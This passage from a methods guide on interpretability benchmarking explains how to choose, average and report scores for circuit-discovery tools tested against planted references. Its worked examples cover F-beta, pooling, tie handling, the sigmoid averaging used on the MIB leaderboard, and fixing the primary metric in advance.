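If both scores are well above chance, the disagreement comes from the heads that appear on only one of the two lists. The researcher can run the nine or ten shared heads alone. If the behavior persists, the tool's extra heads are unnecessary and its precision really is about 0.6. If the behavior fails, at least some of the extra heads contribute to it and are missing from the reference. The reference heads that the tool missed might be backups, which matter only when other heads are ablated. To check, the researcher can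 ablate the shared heads in the full model, with and without also ablating the missed ones. If the missed heads make no difference in either test, they probably don't belong in the reference.

These checks also depend on the choice of ablation. Seth and colleagues note that changing it can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods, so CircuitKIT reports six diagnostics instead of a single faithfulness score. With a hand-made reference, even a full set of checks may leave it unclear whether the tool or the reference is wrong. A planted reference makes this easier to tell, because the experimenter can look up what each head was trained to do.

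## Choosing, averaging and reporting scores

Every score described so far misgrades some kind of answer, so an experimenter has to decide which failures matter for the claim being tested. Researchers in image analysis often just follow custom, as the organizers did in 24% of the competitions that Reinke and colleagues surveyed. This keeps results comparable with older ones, but it can also preserve a bad choice for years.

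*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) offers researchers a procedure for choosing metrics, so that they need not rely on custom. Seventy-three experts developed it over five workshops and nine surveys.

### Describing the problem before choosing a metric

The procedure starts with a *problem fingerprint*, a list of properties that the user fills in before looking at any metric. Some concern what the user needs, such as whether exact boundaries matter or whether one kind of error is worse than another. Others concern the targets (whether they are small or shaped like tubes), the data (whether the reference is noisy) and the algorithm's output (whether it can be empty).

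A flowchart then uses these properties to choose metrics. For outlining objects, it starts with Dice or IoU and switches to F-beta if one type of error matters more than the other. It drops overlap scores if the targets are consistently small and the reference may be noisy. It usually adds a boundary score, because no single metric covers everything a user needs. The recommendations for outlining an embryo under a microscope and a liver in a CT scan are almost the same, since each is a single large object.

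Maier-Hein and colleagues argue that the metric should depend on the question and never on the algorithm. For example, training a network to maximize Dice is no reason to grade it by Dice. Their rule conflicts with Karagoz and colleagues' advice to match the metric to the shape of a tool's heatmaps.

The evidence for the procedure is agreement among experts. In the final vote, no more than 7% disagreed with any part of it, but Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge that no one knows which metric is best for a given use. Experimenters with a planted reference are better off because they can test metrics on deliberately damaged answers.

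Circuits don't fit neatly into the procedure's categories. Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend AUROC by default for classifying whole images, but rule it out for detecting objects because true negatives can't be counted there. A circuit does have a countable number of true negatives, but many of them may be inert edges, which are little help in judging the tool. It is therefore safer to treat circuit discovery as detection, which favors average precision or a plot of recall against the number of wrong edges.

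### Five questions about a localization claim

For planted tests, a much shorter fingerprint is enough:

1. **Which error costs more?** Use F-beta to give the worse error more weight, or Dice if neither is worse.
2. **How large are the planted sets, and how much do they vary?** Print the raw counts for small sets. If sizes vary widely, report each size range separately.
3. **Does the tool return a fixed set or a score for every element?** A fixed set calls for an overlap score, and a ranking calls for average precision. If the user will apply a cutoff, the experimenter should choose it on separate test cases.
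4. **Does distance mean anything?** If it does, as for pixels and time steps, add a distance score.
5. **Could the reference contain redundant parts?** If the network can do without some planted elements, the score shouldn't penalize a tool for leaving them out. If the user needs to find every backup mechanism, each one needs its own recall.

A user may also have a fixed target, such as finding 95% of the planted edges. Maier-Hein and colleagues suggest fixing one score at the target and reporting the other, which here means reporting precision at 95% recall. The earlier ranking, which puts 90 of the 100 planted edges first and the other ten last, has an average precision of 0.90. Its precision at 95% recall is only 0.01, because reaching that recall requires accepting all 9,900 wrong edges.

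The table turns these questions into default choices. Each companion score catches a typical failure of the main one.

| Claim | Main score | Companion score | Chance baseline to print |
|---|---|---|---|
| These edges or heads form the circuit | Dice or F-beta | Recall for each mechanism, or path recall | Random set of the same size |
| These edges matter most, in this order | Average precision | AUROC | Prevalence for average precision, 0.5 for AUROC |
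| The network used this whole region | Rank accuracy | Mass accuracy | Prevalence, plus an edge detector's score |
| The network used something in this region | Mass accuracy | Share of attribution on each cue the network must use | Prevalence, plus an edge detector's score |
| The event happened here (pixels or time steps) | IoU | Mean average surface distance | Same shape at random positions |
| These latents are the network's features | Share of planted features matched one-to-one above a set cosine | F1 of firing for the same pairs | Random directions, plus an autoencoder with random weights |

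### The 10,000-edge circuit, step by step

In the running example, a tool returns 120 edges, including 80 of the 100 planted ones. Suppose a researcher wants to switch off the behavior by ablating those 120 edges. The planted edges form three mechanisms of 80, 10 and 10 edges, and each can produce the behavior on its own.

Missing an edge is worse here than including a wrong one, because a missed edge may let the behavior continue, so the researcher uses F-beta with β = 2 as the main score. The researcher also reports recall for each mechanism, because the mechanisms differ greatly in size and can substitute for one another. Ranking and distance scores don't apply, because the tool returns a fixed set of edges and distance between edges has no meaning here. Before seeing any results, the researcher decides to reject any tool that finds less than half of any mechanism's edges and to rank the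 rest by F-beta.

Suppose the original tool's 80 hits include 76 edges from the first mechanism, 4 from the second and none from the third. Suppose a rival tool also returns 120 edges, and its hits include 56 from the first mechanism, 7 from the second and 7 from the third.

| | Original tool | Rival | 120 random edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 80 | 70 | 1.2 |
| False positives | 40 | 50 | 118.8 |
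| False negatives | 20 | 30 | 98.8 |
| F-beta, β = 2 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Recall for each mechanism | 0.95, 0.40, 0 | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.01 each |

The original tool has the higher F-beta but fails the rule, because ablating its edges would leave one of the three mechanisms untouched. Ablating the rival's edges would damage all three. The original tool would also have won on Dice, by 0.73 to 0.64.

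### How averaging can reverse a ranking

Most comparisons cover several test cases, and the tools' ranking can depend on how the experimenter combines the scores. Suppose tool A has an IoU of 1.0 on one case and 0 on another, while tool B has 0.4 on both. The last two rows of the table show pooled scores, calculated by adding up the hits and errors across cases before computing a single IoU. These scores assume that A returns as many edges as were planted, and that B finds 40% of the planted edges and returns no wrong ones.

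| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| IoU on the two cases | 1.0, 0 | 0.4, 0.4 |
| Dice on the two cases | 1.0, 0 | 0.57, 0.57 |
| Mean IoU | **0.50** | 0.40 |
| Mean Dice | 0.50 | **0.57** |
| Pooled IoU, 200 planted edges in the first case and 20 in the second | **0.83** | 0.40 |
| Pooled IoU, 20 planted edges in the first case and 200 in the second | 0.05 | **0.40** |

IoU and Dice always rank two tools the same way on a single case, but their averages can disagree because Dice rises more slowly as IoU increases. Raising IoU from 0 to 0.4 adds 0.57 to Dice, while raising it from 0.4 to 1.0 adds only 0.43. Averaging Dice therefore favors a tool with even results, such as B. Readers who can use only near-perfect answers should still prefer A, while those who need a rough indication every time should prefer B. Reporting the score for every case lets both groups decide.

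Pooling all cases before computing a score gives the largest cases the most weight. Reinke and colleagues found that TorchMetrics, a popular software library, pooled the pixels of all images by default when calculating Dice, so good results on large objects could hide failures on small ones. Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend scoring each image and then averaging, because pixels from the same image are not independent. Pooling makes sense if the user cares about the total number of errors, for example because someone has to check every returned edge.

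Test cases can also come in groups. Suppose a tool scores 0.9 on 60 images from one network and 0.5 on ten images from each of four others. The average over images is 0.74, but averaging within each network and then across networks gives 0.58. The lower figure better predicts how the tool will do on a new network.

Another option is to rank the tools on each case and average the ranks, so that no case counts for more than another. A and B then tie, with one win each. But ranks depend on which other tools are included. If a weak tool C is added, with IoUs of 0.2 and 0.1, it beats A on the second case. A's average rank becomes 2 and B's becomes 1.5, so B wins although neither tool's answers have changed.

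### Ties and empty answers

Tools often give many edges the same score, and software packages handle these ties differently. Reinke and colleagues compare the evaluation rules of two image benchmarks. COCO processes predictions with equal scores one at a time, while CityScapes processes them together.

The handling of ties can greatly change the average precision for circuits. Suppose the tool that returns 120 edges scores each of them 1 and all others 0. Processing ties together gives the earlier average precision of 0.54. Processing them one at a time gives 0.94 if the planted edges come first in the file and 0.37 if they come last. Experimenters should process ties together, or at least average over many random orderings of them.

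If a tool returns no edges, its precision is 0/0, and some programs drop such cases from the average. A tool that has a Dice score of 0.8 on five networks and returns no edges on five others would then average 0.8. Counting the empty answers as 0 gives 0.4.

For outlining objects, Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend replacing missing values with the worst possible score. Distances have no fixed maximum, so for those they suggest using the length of the image's diagonal. For object detection, if the algorithm reported nothing in an image and missed every object there, they leave that image out of the average for precision, since the miss already lowers recall. They do the same for F1, which is harder to defend. If a planted circuit exists and the tool returns nothing, the count-based formula gives an F1 of 0 without dividing by zero, so the average should include that 0.

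The reference is empty when an experimenter includes a control network with nothing planted in it. A tool that returns nothing for that network should get the maximum score. Dice is 0 for any other answer, whether the tool returns one edge or a thousand, so reporting the number of edges returned on the controls, separately from the average, is more informative.

### MIB's leaderboard

The circuit leaderboard of Mueller and colleagues combines results from several tasks and language models. It shows a plain average and a second figure called "Score", which passes each result through a sigmoid function before averaging:

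$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Mueller and colleagues explain that the results can have different ranges, and the sigmoid keeps any one column from dominating. The resulting scale is confusing for circuit-model distance (CMD), where 0 is perfect, because a perfect tool gets 0.50 and the random baseline gets about 0.67. The sigmoid is nearly straight over this range, so the order of the tools rarely changes.

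The circuit performance ratio (CPR) has a wider range, and applying the sigmoid to it can change which method ranks first. The table uses the published results for indirect object identification on the public test set. It covers the two models on which Mueller and colleagues ran exact edge patching.

| Method | CPR, GPT-2 | CPR, Qwen-2.5 | Plain average | Average of sigmoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
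| Exact edge patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | **1.755** | 0.840 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.740 | **0.850** |
| EAP-IG, activations | 1.82 | 1.63 | 1.725 | 0.848 |

Exact patching drops from first to last because the sigmoid flattens at high values. Its lead of 0.45 over EAP-IG (inputs) on GPT-2 shrinks to 0.045, but its deficit of 0.42 on Qwen-2.5 shrinks only to 0.066.

For CMD, a clearer option would be to divide each result by the random baseline for the same column and subtract the ratio from 1. Random rankings would then score 0 and perfect ones would score 1. Exact patching would score 0.97 on GPT-2 and 0.32 on Qwen-2.5, which makes its failure on Qwen-2.5 easy to see.

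Missing results can also make averages misleading. The mask-learning method UGS needs too much memory for the larger models, so it has only three published CMD values, which average 0.09. EAP-IG (activations) also averages 0.09, but over 11 columns that include much harder tasks. On the three columns they share, EAP-IG averages 0.03. The leaderboard recalculates its averages when a user filters by model or task, and anyone comparing methods with missing results should likewise recalculate the averages over the columns they share.

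### How stable is the ranking?

The plain averages of the top two methods in the CPR table differ by only 0.015. On MIB's private test set, EAP-IG (inputs) comes first by the plain average too, with 1.810 against 1.795 for the other method. A lead this small depends on which prompts were in the test.

Reinke and colleagues warn that changing the data, the averaging method or the ranking scheme can change who wins a competition. One way to check whether a ranking is stable is to resample the test cases many times, with replacement, and rank the tools on each sample. With only the two cases from the averaging example, A wins 75% of the samples by mean IoU and B wins 75% by mean Dice, and neither result is strong enough to name a winner.

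To estimate how a tool will do on new networks, an experimenter should resample whole networks. Resampling edges or prompts from one network makes the ranking look more certain than it is, because it leaves out the differences between networks. Tools that involve randomness also need several runs with different seeds. Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend plotting the individual values and reporting the full counts of hits and errors. Readers can also use these counts to calculate other scores.

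### Fixing the choice in advance

One objection to recommending several metrics is that authors can calculate many scores and feature the most flattering one. If two tools are equally good and five scores are independent, each tool has a 97% chance of winning on at least one score. Real scores are correlated, which lowers that chance, but authors have many more than five to choose from. The heatmap study by Karagoz and colleagues alone has 32 combinations of reference, metric and soft or hard version, before anyone chooses a cutoff.

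Choosing the score before seeing the results is better than just reporting a single score, which authors could still pick afterward. Maier-Hein and colleagues distinguish primary metrics, which determine the ranking, from secondary ones, which add detail or keep results comparable with other papers. Authors can do the same for a planted benchmark by publishing their choice of primary score before testing any tool, together with the cutoff, the averaging method and the rules for ties and empty answers. They can then report any number of secondary scores without changing the winner.

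An experimenter may discover that the score chosen in advance was the wrong one, for example because most edges in the network are inert and push every AUROC close to 1. The experimenter should then report the planned score, the replacement and the reason for the change, and use the replacement as the primary score only on new test cases.
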